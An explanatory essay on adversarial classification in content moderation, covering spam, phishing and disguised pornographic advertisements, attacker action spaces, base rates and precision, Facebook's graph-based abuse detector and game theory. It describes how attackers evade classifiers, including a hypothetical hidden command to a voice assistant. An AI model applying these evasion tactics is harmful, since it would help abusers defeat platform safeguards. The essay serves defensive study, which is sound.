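# Who controls the data in adversarial classification: attackers, platforms and human judgement

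## The problem and its basic terms

Adversarial classification means sorting inputs into classes when some of the people supplying them want the sorting to go wrong. Email providers face this problem with spam, banks with fraud, antivirus companies with malicious software, and social networks with pictures and posts that break their rules. In each case a program does most of the sorting, and the people it blocks watch what gets through and change their next attempt.

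*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker called the "content troll", who wants to get objectionable material of any kind onto a social network. The troll will make large, obvious changes to a picture to get it past the screening program, provided that viewers can still see what it shows. According to the paper, "neither the attacker nor the defender completely control the data distribution" in this contest, so three questions become crucial: how the game repeats, what makes two pictures count as the same picture, and when humans flag violations.

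They leave all three open. The remark is a single sentence in a long paper about something else, but it describes the usual situation of a large platform fairly well. A troll controls only the troll's own uploads. Other people upload holiday photographs, and a filter strict enough to stop every troll would also remove many of those. The network can rewrite its filter and close accounts, but it cannot choose what people send.

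### What a classifier learns from

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, here usually "violating" or "allowed". Programmers can write one by hand, as a list of forbidden words for instance, but most classifiers now learn from examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the textbook account. The builder collects training data: a set of inputs x, each with a label y, which is somebody's judgement of the input's true class. A learning algorithm then looks through a family F of possible functions and picks the one whose answers disagree least with the labels:

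f* = the f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a penalty, zero when the answer f(xᵢ) matches the label yᵢ. The sum runs over the training examples and nothing else, so a low total is no proof that the classifier works on new inputs. To check that, the builder keeps back some labelled examples, the test data, and counts the errors there. A violating picture that the classifier lets through is a false negative; an allowed picture that it flags is a false positive. (Researchers also say "test time" for the whole period in which a classifier is in use, so an attack "at test time" is an attack on the live system.)

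An error count from test data predicts later errors only if later inputs resemble the test set. More precisely, the data distribution has to stay the same. This is the set of probabilities with which different inputs, and their true classes, reach the classifier. It includes how common cat photographs and banned pictures are, and how many of the banned ones are blurry. Barreno and colleagues use the word stationarity for the assumption that future data will have the same distribution as the training set. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to security researchers, Goodfellow (2018) gives the fuller assumption on which most machine learning relies, that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). Every input comes from the same distribution, and no input depends on the ones before it. Drawing numbered balls from an urn, and putting each one back before the next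 draw, satisfies both conditions. If uploads met both conditions, a filter that errs on 2 per cent of its test data would err on about 2 per cent of uploads.

Attackers can send unusual inputs, which breaks the assumption that all examples come from the same distribution. One of Goodfellow's examples is a stop sign that attackers have altered to confuse a vision system. Goodfellow made another without any mathematics, by looking for a strange setting and photographing an apple in a mesh bag with a phone. A leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". Goodfellow's family were not sure it was an apple either, but they could tell it was fruit.

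The assumption that inputs are independent fails when an attacker finds one input that gets through and sends it repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues call the crudest form of this tactic the test set attack. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) criticises researchers for concentrating on unusual inputs and largely neglecting repeated ones, although their defences against unusual inputs do nothing to stop repetition.

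A troll can do both, so a network that measures a 2 per cent error rate on a random sample of last month's uploads has learned how its filter treats ordinary users, but very little about how well the filter will work against the troll.

### The rules of the game

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a classifier err. Gilmer and colleagues use this definition knowing that it is broader than much other usage. The input does not have to be a slight alteration of an innocent one, and the attack does not have to succeed. Goodfellow points out that if only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition.

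The attacker is anyone who designs such inputs. The defender is whoever builds and runs the classifier and the rules around it, which for uploads means the platform. What each can do varies so much from case to case that Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to specify it before they claim to have made anything secure.

Their list begins with the attacker's goal. A targeted attack needs one particular error. For example, an intruder at a door with face recognition must pass for somebody on the access list. An untargeted attack, such as getting spam past a filter, works with any error. Goodfellow adds that the two sides' interests need not be exact opposites, since the defender may want as many right answers as possible while the attacker gains only from a few specific mistakes.

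Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals and training data, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Gilmer and colleagues think the limited version might suit social networks, because a site could ban someone at the first attempt to upload a pornographic picture. That may be optimistic, since Goodfellow, discussing detectors of faked images, expects an attacker to upload candidates from several anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags, with no penalty for the failures.

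The rules must also specify who moves first, because the side that moves second can respond to what the other has done. They must also set whether the game ends after one exchange or continues indefinitely, as it does with spam.

That leaves the attacker's action space, meaning the set of inputs that the attacker may send, and with it the starting point. Some attackers can begin from any input they like. Others have to work with one that chance or circumstance gives them. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces:

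| Action space | Does the attacker choose the starting point? | What the finished input must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | No | No human can tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | No | It keeps the original's content: a picture of a certain person must clearly still show that person |
| Non-suspicious input | Yes | A human would take it for a real input |
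| Content-constrained input | Yes | It carries a certain kind of content or function |
| Unconstrained input | Yes | Nothing |

Video piracy is an example of a content-preserving attack. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that compares streams with the original broadcast. The pirate has to show that match, but the stream can look quite different from the broadcast. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers put up with it because they are knowingly taking part in the piracy.

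The paper's hypothetical example of a non-suspicious input is a television advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a home security system. People in the room must not notice anything odd in the advertisement. The paper acknowledges that the example works only if somebody is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything up to the camera because nobody else is watching, so the input there is unconstrained.

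Spam, malicious software and content trolling are all content-constrained attacks. Each has a payload, the content or function that the attack must keep to serve its purpose. The payload is an advertisement in spam, a program that still does its damage in malicious software, and an objectionable picture in trolling. A troll with a thousand banned pictures needs only one that the filter misses, but the person behind what Gilmer and colleagues call a revenge porn attack has to get through compromising pictures of one particular victim, even if the site and the filter are the same.

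"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product, service or system whose attackers would have to use an indistinguishable perturbation, a change that nobody could see. Attackers might well prefer a subtle change, for deniability or to delay detection, but they would not need one.

### Small changes to random pictures

The gap mattered because most of the research on defences at the time assumed something very close to the missing case. The interest went back to a finding that Christian Szegedy and co-authors published in 2013. They took photographs that a neural network classified correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, and got a different answer from the network. Defence researchers turned this into a game with fixed rules. The attacker receives a random image x with true class y and may add to it any change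 δ whose size stays below a limit ε, choosing the δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here L is the classifier's loss and ‖δ‖ is a measure of distance, often the largest change to any single pixel. The score is the share of random images that the classifier gets wrong after the worst such change, or the worst that the researchers could find. According to Gilmer and colleagues, well over fifty papers use these rules and state security as their motive.

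Almost none of these rules apply on a social network. Trolls are not given a random image to alter, and they don't need to hide the alteration, because the people who see the picture are their audience and are not there to screen it. The usual distance measures are also a poor guide to what people see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye, yet for most images it is a large change by any of these measures. Attackers who have a choice also use the easiest method. The literature's favourite scenario was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is much easier.

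Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The best defence under the standard rules came from Aleksander Madry and co-authors, and nobody had broken it when attackers could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues dropped that limit but altered only the background, not the pixels on or near the digit's strokes, so a person could still read the digit. The classifier's robustness fell to 0 per cent. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle and used no knowledge of the model, found an error after a median of six tries.

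Handwritten digits are very different from a platform's uploads, and nobody had designed the defence for this kind of attack. But the troll's action space includes changes like these, and here resistance to small changes gave no protection against them. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed also made more errors on unaltered test images than a classifier with no defence. On a platform, such errors would mean removing ordinary pictures by mistake or letting banned ones through even when nobody had altered them.

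*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) soon offered a counterexample to the claim that no real attacker needs an invisible change. It considered ad blockers that recognise advertisements by how they look on the page. An ad network wants a specific advertisement to get past the blocker, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets through. It can study the classifier because the blocker runs on the user's own machine, and it needs to alter the advertisement without the user noticing. *AdVersarial* also showed how one Facebook user could post a doctored picture that made such a blocker hide another user's post. The small-change setting therefore describes some real attackers, those who must use a given input and have a copy of the classifier to practise on. It does not fit the troll, who can pick another picture and will not usually have a copy of the platform's filter.

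Goodfellow, one of the 2018 paper's five authors, defended the setting on different grounds. The paper prints the disagreement, partly in a footnote that calls research on small changes a useful form of basic research. In the lecture a month earlier, Goodfellow had explained that small changes make labelling easier. Measuring how a classifier does on inputs unlike its test data requires correct labels, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. A small enough change cannot turn a cat into a dog, so the altered image can keep the original's label. On this view, researchers should set the limit ε as high as they can without changing the true class, and whether people can see the change matters little. Goodfellow calls the game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient, and says that it does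 not model real security. He also said in the lecture that he had hoped some simple method would do well both in the toy game and outside it, but that the best defences so far worked only in the game.

Both camps agreed that the toy game did not represent real attacks, but disagreed about how much effort it deserved. Seven years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe it as largely unsolved. They agree with Goodfellow about its scientific value, because a field that cannot make progress on carefully defined problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones, such as keeping a language model from producing "harmful" text. They ask only that researchers make clear whether a paper is about real vulnerabilities or scientific understanding. In their view, resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which seems right for platforms too.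 A troll who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a filter that fails the toy test has a weakness that a troll could in principle exploit. It may still have many other weaknesses if it passes.

### Earlier work on spam

Spam researchers had met much of this before. In 2003 Tom Fawcett of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories observed that his fellow researchers generally treated spam as "a static text classification problem", which real spam is not. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a formal game in which the spammer is penalized for every change to a message. On a collection with 481 spam messages, their ordinary filter missed 94. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the same filter missed all 481, while a filter that anticipated the trick missed 93. Dalvi and colleagues distinguished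 this problem from ordinary drift, in which data change over time with or without an attacker, because here the data change in response to the classifier. Their spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked instead how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it.

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks by whether they corrupt the training data or only probe the finished classifier, whether they slip bad inputs through or cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable, and how narrow the target is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) described a game in which the defender first picks a learning algorithm, the attacker then chooses how to tamper with the training data and later inputs, and the learning and scoring follow. They also reported substantial evidence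 that real adversaries frequently try to break the assumptions that data points are independent and come from a stable distribution. Legitimate data got less attention. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, legitimate messages come from one fixed distribution, and the spammer can alter only the spam.

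## Who supplies which part of the data

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game the legitimate mail never changed. On a real platform it does, and so does the amount of abuse that arrives with it. The incoming data are a mixture of two sources:

P_t = (1 − π_t)·B_t + π_t·A_t

The data distribution at time t, P_t, is a mixture of B_t, the distribution of inputs from ordinary users, and A_t, the distribution of inputs from attackers. The attack share π_t is the fraction of all inputs that attackers send. If π_t is 1 per cent, each new upload has a 1 per cent chance of coming from A_t and otherwise comes from B_t. The platform sees the upload but not which distribution it came from.

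Ordinary users can also break the rules. Someone who posts a banned picture without trying to evade detection is not an attacker and belongs in B_t.

Attackers choose A_t and have much of the control over the attack share, π_t, because they decide how much to send. Ordinary users determine B_t without meaning to, and they also affect π_t. If a cup final brings in ten times the usual number of posts, π_t drops even though attackers have changed nothing. The platform's rules and sign-up checks affect who sends what, and the platform decides what to count, though it writes none of the material itself.

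### What attackers send

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) looked for attackers' pictures on two Chinese services, the discussion site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both prohibit pornography, but advertisers post it anyway, mostly to sell sexual apps and videos, and distort the pictures so that screening programs will not recognise them. Between March and August 2018, the researchers collected 4,042,698 images from busy forums and from the comments under popular accounts. Their own detection program picked out 4,353 disguised advertisements.

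The disguises were plainly visible, and many were effects available in ordinary picture-editing software. The researchers submitted the images to four screening programs, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. The best program recognised 39.7 per cent of the images, and 35.6 per cent got past all four. These figures somewhat understate the programs' performance, because an image counted as a disguised advertisement only if at least one of the four had missed it.

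Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for pictures with the invisible changes that most researchers had studied. They found none that evaded all four programs. Their own program might have been unable to detect such pictures, so they tested it on 200 that they made with a standard research method to fool Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, while their program detected 196.

The advertisers were limited in what they could do because each picture had to carry a contact, such as a web address or QR code, and show enough to interest a customer. The researchers built their program around these two needs. It set aside pictures with no text or code, then located the people in the rest and examined each figure separately, on the assumption that the advertiser must have left some part fairly clear.

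Attackers also need accounts, and the advertisements came from 3,080 on Tieba and 472 on Weibo. By the end of August, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the Tieba accounts. Among those still open on the two sites, the researchers identified 377 that spammers had taken over from ordinary people. Such an account supplies B_t for years, then starts supplying A_t after the takeover.

Phishing pages imitate a known company's website to collect passwords. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect these pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to judge them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks known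 for decades.

The gradient in the paper's title shows how to adjust each pixel to raise the classifier's loss fastest. Most attacks in the research literature depend on it. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of its use in these pages or in a public database of AI incidents, though they accept that they cannot prove that nobody uses it.

The phishing evidence may miss the best attacks because it comes from cases the detector was uncertain about. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that measures how closely a page resembles those of known brands. It blocks a page if its confidence that the page is an imitation is high, lets the page through if its confidence is low, and sends anything in between to a queue for a human analyst. A skilled attacker with a gradient would aim for low confidence, and a page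 that got there would never enter the queue. This problem affects the image study less, because the researchers used a program the advertisers had never encountered to search everything they had collected.

Skill and time also limit attackers, but researchers tend to measure these limits badly. They usually count queries, the inputs an attacker submits before one works. Apruzzese and colleagues re-examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal working for money might well prefer the quicker method, even though it takes more queries.

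A phisher has to get a page past the detector without making visitors suspicious, whereas viewers of a pornographic advertisement don't mind the distortion. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector at its strict threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including people with expertise in computing, but most participants easily recognised others as fakes.

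*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) compared phishing pages altered to evade a detection program with unaltered ones, in two studies with 470 participants. Participants were better at spotting altered pages from real attackers than unaltered phishing pages, so evading the program can mean fooling fewer people. The effect depended on the kind of change. Participants took pages with altered wording for genuine in 11 per cent of responses, compared with 49 per cent for one purely visual change. They knew they were looking for phishing, so people in a hurry would presumably do worse.

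In a larger, later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages, collected over 25 months to July 2023. The detectors performed 20.7 per cent worse than on the tidier collections their designers had used. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that some attackers had exploited the way a detector's stages fit together, while others had made quite simple changes to a company's logo.

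Even this collection is not a representative sample of A_t. A fifth of the groups of similar pages held four-fifths of the screenshots, so Ji and colleagues took at most 1,000 pages from each group. They had already dropped the groups with only a few pages. Both decisions make sense for comparing detectors, but the resulting score leaves out the rarest attacks. It also does not measure the share of phishing pages that a detector would stop on an average day, when a few mass campaigns may account for most of the traffic.

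Image generators have added a new source of unfamiliar inputs. Safety classifiers trained on real-world images do worse on generated ones, which differ from photographs in quality, style and layout. Both attackers and ordinary users, such as someone making a birthday card, can use these generators, so generated images change A_t and B_t together. A platform therefore cannot treat signs that an image was generated as signs of an attack.

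### What ordinary users change

Nobody coordinates B_t, and the data can drift without any attacker. An earthquake fills a network with pictures of injured people, a song popularizes a new word, or a service opens in another country, where users write in a language that is rare in the classifier's training data.

Ordinary users also disguise their words. On TikTok, people who discuss suicide, often to support one another, write "unalive" because they believe the app hides posts containing the usual words. They are breaking no rule, but spammers misspell words for much the same reason, and a filter that has learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of spam will not reliably distinguish the two groups.

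The advertisements that Yuan and colleagues collected show how the two vocabularies mix. More than 200 of the images replaced sensitive words with jargon, emoji or characters that sound similar. Some used the Chinese word for "penguin" to mean the messaging service QQ, whose icon is a penguin. A filter could learn to block that word, but it would also block harmless posts about penguins. In late July 2018 the slang word "skr" was in fashion on the Chinese internet, and 13 of the advertisements on Weibo included it, so a word that had belonged to B_t now appeared in A_t as well. The word had nothing to do with the videos for sale, and the researchers think the spammers used it to get attention.

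Companies count as ordinary users in this sense. When they redesign their login pages and logos, a phishing detector that compares pages with a stored list of logos becomes outdated. Ji and colleagues identify these fixed lists as a weakness of two of the detectors they tested. To keep the list current, the defender has to track design changes at hundreds of firms that aren't trying to evade detection.

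Facebook ran into a simpler form of the problem with an experimental spam classifier. One of its inputs was whether a user had posted a link. Because spammers post links far more often than other people do, the classifier came to depend on that input and flagged almost everyone who posted a link. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain a design decision discussed below. Such a classifier's false positives would also rise sharply on a day when ordinary users were all sharing the same news story.

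### What an alarm is worth

The attack share matters even when A_t and B_t stay fixed, because it determines how many of the classifier's alarms are right. Suppose for simplicity that everything attackers send is violating and everything ordinary users send is allowed. Let d be the detection rate, the fraction of attacks that the classifier flags, and let f be its false positive rate. Out of all inputs, a fraction πd are attacks that it flags and a fraction (1 − π)f are allowed inputs that it flags by mistake. Precision, the fraction of flagged inputs that really are violating, is therefore

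precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Take a classifier that detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of allowed inputs, and send it 100,000 inputs:

| Attack share | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Allowed inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 2% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |

With an attack share of 1 per cent, about half the alarms are false. If nine attackers in ten give up, the share falls to about 0.1 per cent and more than nine alarms in ten are false, although the classifier treats each kind of input as it did before. In the last row, the attack share is back at 1 per cent, but a new piece of slang has doubled the false positive rate. Precision drops from 49 to 32 per cent without any change in the attackers' behaviour or the classifier.

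The middle row implies that a platform that improves its sign-up checks and keeps most attackers out will lower the attack share for every later classifier. The precision of those classifiers will then fall, and an engineer who watches only precision may conclude that something has broken.

Attacks can make up less than 1 per cent of real data. Yuan and colleagues found that disguised advertisements made up 0.42 per cent of the images they collected from Weibo and 0.09 per cent of those from Tieba. In a smaller check on Twitter, they found 6 among 80,000 images, or less than 0.01 per cent. They attribute the difference to China's strict ban on explicit content, which gives advertisers there a stronger reason to disguise their pictures. All three figures exclude images that the sites had already removed, so they are not shares of all uploads.

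Their own detector reached a precision of 91 per cent in a test where half the images were disguised advertisements, but that figure would not carry over to a site where one image in a thousand is. The test used 250 disguised advertisements and 250 other images, and produced 21 false alarms, a false positive rate of 8.4 per cent. At that rate, the four million images in the full collection would have produced some 340,000 false alarms, but the researchers report finding only 4,353 images in all. Either the 250 other images were much harder to classify than most, or people had removed the mistakes; the paper does call its finds "confirmed".

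A high detection rate may be useless if the detector also flags most legitimate pages. PhishZoo, one of the seven phishing detectors that Ji and colleagues tested, caught 78.25 per cent of phishing pages but also flagged 93.2 per cent of legitimate ones. At those rates, a flagged page is slightly less likely to be phishing than a page picked at random.

### What the platform can shape

A platform influences both sources before any classifier sees an input. It can demand a phone number at sign-up or limit how many friend requests an account may send in an hour. Rate limits are easy to build, but some abuse must happen before an account reaches the threshold. Product design also affects where spam appears. Spammers on Weibo favoured comments under popular accounts because the site put its largest audiences there.

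Facebook's spam detection has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. The earlier layers, not all of which use machine learning, stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many variants to see what gets through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so attackers may not be able to tell what triggered detection. The last classifier receives only the events that earlier layers let pass, so the share of attacks in its data can differ from the share in all events.

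The platform also decides whether to count accounts, posts or views, and the measured share of attacks depends on that choice. A fake account that posts a thousand times adds one to a count of accounts and a thousand to a count of posts. If nobody opens the posts, it adds almost nothing to a count of views.

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC) system looks for abusive accounts that have got past the company's other defences. Its designers chose its data by first asking what an attacker cannot control. The owner of a fake account decides how many friend requests it sends, but not how many its friends send, let alone what the friends of those friends do.

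DEC therefore classifies an account by its surroundings. It moves outward from the account, usually two steps, through the social graph, the network of links between accounts, groups, posts, photographs, devices and internet addresses. At each neighbour it reads simple properties, such as the age of an account or the size of a group, and then condenses them into statistics such as the average or the share of the most common value. One feature might be the average age of a user's friends. Others describe all the accounts that signed up from the same internet address, which exposes people who create accounts in batches with a script. Combining many routes through the graph with many statistics gives DEC more than 20,000 features per account. To limit computation, it reads at most 50 neighbours for any one feature and draws a new random sample each time it re-examines the account.

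The designers left out all of the account's own properties, partly because of the trouble with links. A spammer who learned that links were suspicious could also put the address inside a picture. The designers were also concerned about age. Attackers often present the owners of fake accounts as young, so a classifier that saw the owner's age might learn to distrust young people. Attackers, by choosing A_t, would then have determined how the platform treated part of B_t.

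So many features require far more labelled examples than human reviewers can provide. Xu and colleagues solved this by training in two stages:

1. A neural network learned from over 30 million accounts that cheaper sources had marked as abusive, along with a random sample of accounts that had no such mark. The cheaper sources were user reports, hand-written rules and the recognisable traces of known attacks. When reviewers checked a sample of these rough labels, 90 to 95 per cent were right. From this material the network learned to compress the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
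2. A set of decision trees learned from those 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that reviewers had judged individually.

In the main test, DEC classified 30,000 abusive and 30,000 harmless accounts that had all passed Facebook's early checks. At a precision of 95 per cent, DEC caught half of the abusive accounts, while a version without the second stage of training caught 22 per cent. A conventional model based on each account's own behaviour could not reach that precision at any setting.

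The researchers also tested DEC on 16,000 accounts drawn at random from all of Facebook, including accounts that other systems had already caught. DEC found 98.1 per cent of the abusive accounts in this sample at the same precision. It found only 50 per cent in the main test, largely because earlier defences had already removed the easy cases from the data.

If half of the test accounts are abusive, catching 50 per cent of them at 95 per cent precision implies a false positive rate of about 2.6 per cent. If only 5 per cent of accounts were abusive, the same rates would give a precision of about 50 per cent. In practice, reviewers checked random samples of the accounts DEC had flagged for a month, and precision never fell below 97 per cent. Presumably Facebook acts only on accounts that score well above the threshold used in the test.

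To measure DEC's effect on the whole network, reviewers also judged 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day. On average, 3.8 per cent were abusive. Adding back the accounts that DEC had removed gives 5.2 per cent, so Xu and colleagues credit the system with a reduction of 27 per cent. This may overstate the effect, because an attacker who loses an account may open another, and some of the accounts counted might never have existed without earlier removals. Facebook reports that DEC took down hundreds of millions of accounts in two years. The system used 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, less than the abusive accounts had been using.

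The researchers saw no sign during the month that attackers had learned to get around the system. A month is short, and the evidence comes from Facebook itself, but the reasoning behind the design is sound. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly argued that an imperfect malware classifier can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

An attacker could still try to mislead DEC by creating a large group of fake accounts and connecting them to one another. Xu and colleagues argue that such a group would either be isolated from other users, which is suspicious, or have links to real people whose behaviour the attacker does not control. An attacker might also send a victim friend requests from many abusive accounts so that DEC would misclassify the victim. DEC does not count requests that the victim has not accepted, and a single bad connection is not enough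 for it to classify an account as abusive. Accounts with little activity and few connections remain hard to classify, though they also do less harm.

Hijacked accounts seem to be a more serious problem, because a thief who takes over a real account also gets its owner's friend connections. Spammers on Tieba and Weibo were hijacking accounts in 2018. The training data for DEC included hijacked accounts, but Xu and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

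### Choosing a classifier for the expected attack share

Since a defence against attacks often causes extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, whether to use it depends on how common attacks are. Let e be a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs and a its error rate on attacks. Its overall error rate is

E(π) = (1 − π)·e + π·a

Plotted against π, this is a straight line that starts at e and ends at a. An undefended classifier typically starts low and climbs steeply. A defended one starts higher and climbs less. Suppose that the defence adds c to the error rate on ordinary inputs and takes g off the error rate on attacks. The two lines cross where (1 − π)c = πg, so the defence reduces the total number of errors only if

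π > c / (c + g)

For instance, a defence that causes one extra mistake per hundred ordinary pictures and prevents thirteen per hundred attacks reduces the total number of mistakes only if attacks make up more than 1/14, or 7.1 per cent, of all pictures.

That figure also appears in a plot by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow that Gilmer and colleagues reprinted in 2018. The plot compares three image classifiers under the small-change rules: one with no defence, one trained with a method called adversarial logit pairing (ALP), and one with an older defence, M-PGD. ALP beat the undefended classifier only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. M-PGD made fewer errors than ALP on ordinary pictures and fewer than the undefended classifier on attacks, but at every attack share one of the other two made fewer errors overall.

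Goodfellow used the plot to argue against assuming either that an attacker is never present or that one always is. By this measure the undefended classifier would suit many platforms. The disguised advertisements on Weibo made up 0.42 per cent of images and the abusive accounts on Facebook made up 3.8 per cent of accounts, both below the example's break-even point of 7.1 per cent. But the calculation counts every error equally. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary picture, the break-even point falls to about 0.8 per cent. Email providers give more weight to mistakes on ordinary messages, because losing an important message is worse than letting some spam through.

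The plot is of historical interest only, because ALP turned out to be much weaker than it looked. Kannan and co-authors had estimated its error rate on attacks with just a ten-step search for the worst small change. A search that stops early can miss changes that would have worked and make a defence look better than it is. In July 2018 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye searched more thoroughly, and the accuracy of an ALP classifier on attacked images fell to 0.6 per cent. Because the defence saves so few attacked images, g is close to zero and the break-even point moves towards 100 per cent.

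The method of comparison is still usable even though the defence failed, but it treats π, the attack share, as a fixed number that the platform can look up. Attackers can change it. If a platform adopts a good defence because attacks are common, and the attackers then leave for an easier target, the attack share may drop below the break-even point while the defence continues to burden ordinary users.

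## Who adapts to whom: order of play and speed of updating

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender gains greatly if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then respond to the attacker's move. Any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's current model, however elaborate, produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a new classifier on them. If an advertiser always blurs banned pictures in the same way, a classifier trained on a few thousand blurred pictures should learn to recognise the blur.

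A defense fitted to one distribution of attacks stops working when the attack depends on the model, because each new classifier then brings a new distribution. Several research groups had published detectors that picked out adversarial images by their statistical properties, and these could work as long as the attack stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks against the detectors and broke many of them. Gilmer and colleagues think the field might have avoided this cycle if researchers had specified in each paper who was supposed to move first.

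### Moving first and moving second

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) moves first and the other (the follower) sees that move before replying. The follower chooses a best response, the reply that is best for the follower given the leader's move. A leader who can predict that reply picks the move that will turn out best after the follower responds, and the resulting pair of moves is a Stackelberg equilibrium. When neither player sees the other's choice, theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

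A small example shows how much the order can matter. Attackers can put an advertisement in the text of a post or behind a link, and the defender can watch only one of the two. The defender loses 0.2 if it watches the one the attackers use, because some advertisements still get through, and 1 if it watches the other. The game is zero-sum, so the attackers gain whatever the defender loses.

| | Attackers use text | Attackers use links |
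|---|---|---|
| Defender watches text | 0.2 | 1 |
| Defender watches links | 1 | 0.2 |

If the defender chooses first and the attackers see the choice, they use the other route and the defender loses 1. If the attackers have to choose first, the defender watches the route they chose and loses 0.2. In symbols, with a for the attackers' choice, d for the defender's and L for the defender's loss,

max over a of min over d of L(a, d) = 0.2, while min over d of max over a of L(a, d) = 1

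The left-hand quantity can never exceed the right-hand one in any zero-sum game, so moving second is never worse there.

When both sides choose in secret, each should toss a coin to choose between links and text. If attackers use links with probability q, a defender who watches links loses 0.2q + (1 − q) on average, and one who watches text loses q + 0.2(1 − q). Both losses equal 0.6 when q is one half. At any other q, the defender could lose less than 0.6 by watching the more likely route.

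The defender still loses only 0.6 if the attackers know that it tosses a coin, as long as they can't see how the coin lands. A defender who must move first should therefore commit to the coin toss rather than to a definite choice.

Real contests are rarely zero-sum, so either side may prefer to move first. For example, a tax office that announces its audit rules in advance may deter people who would have cheated if left to guess them.

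### Costs, disguises and bystanders

In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer disguises a message only if the cheapest disguise that works costs less than delivery is worth. If delivery is worth ten cents and each added word costs one cent, the spammer adds at most nine words. The defender also has costs, including that of measuring each feature of a message.

The defender starts with a filter that takes no account of spammers' tricks. The spammer then works out which disguises take the least effort to get past it, and the defender builds a second filter designed to account for them. Most of the analysis stops there, so the defender moves last, against a spammer who assumes that the first filter is still running. This helps explain why the second filter did so well in the test. A spammer who could see the second filter could adapt again.

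Dalvi and colleagues decided against solving for a Nash equilibrium. The calculation requires the probability of every possible message, and the number of available strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. An equilibrium strategy also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which they thought highly unrealistic.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found the equilibria of a simpler game in which both sides choose at the same time. The defender faces an attacker with probability π, the attack share, and otherwise an ordinary user. Ordinary users behave according to a fixed distribution that both sides know. An attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour v, such as a number of posts and followers, receives a reward R(v), and loses c if the defender detects the attack. The defender gains c from each detection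 and loses f from each false alarm.

Write A(v) for how often attackers use pattern v and B(v) for how often ordinary users do. The defender gains by flagging the pattern only if

π · A(v) · c > (1 − π) · B(v) · f

When attacks make up 1 per cent of cases and a missed attack does as much harm as a false alarm, attackers can use a pattern at up to 99 times the rate of ordinary users before the defender gains by flagging it. In equilibrium, they reach this limit on the patterns that the defender sometimes flags. They concentrate on the most rewarding patterns and use them in largely the same proportions as ordinary users do.

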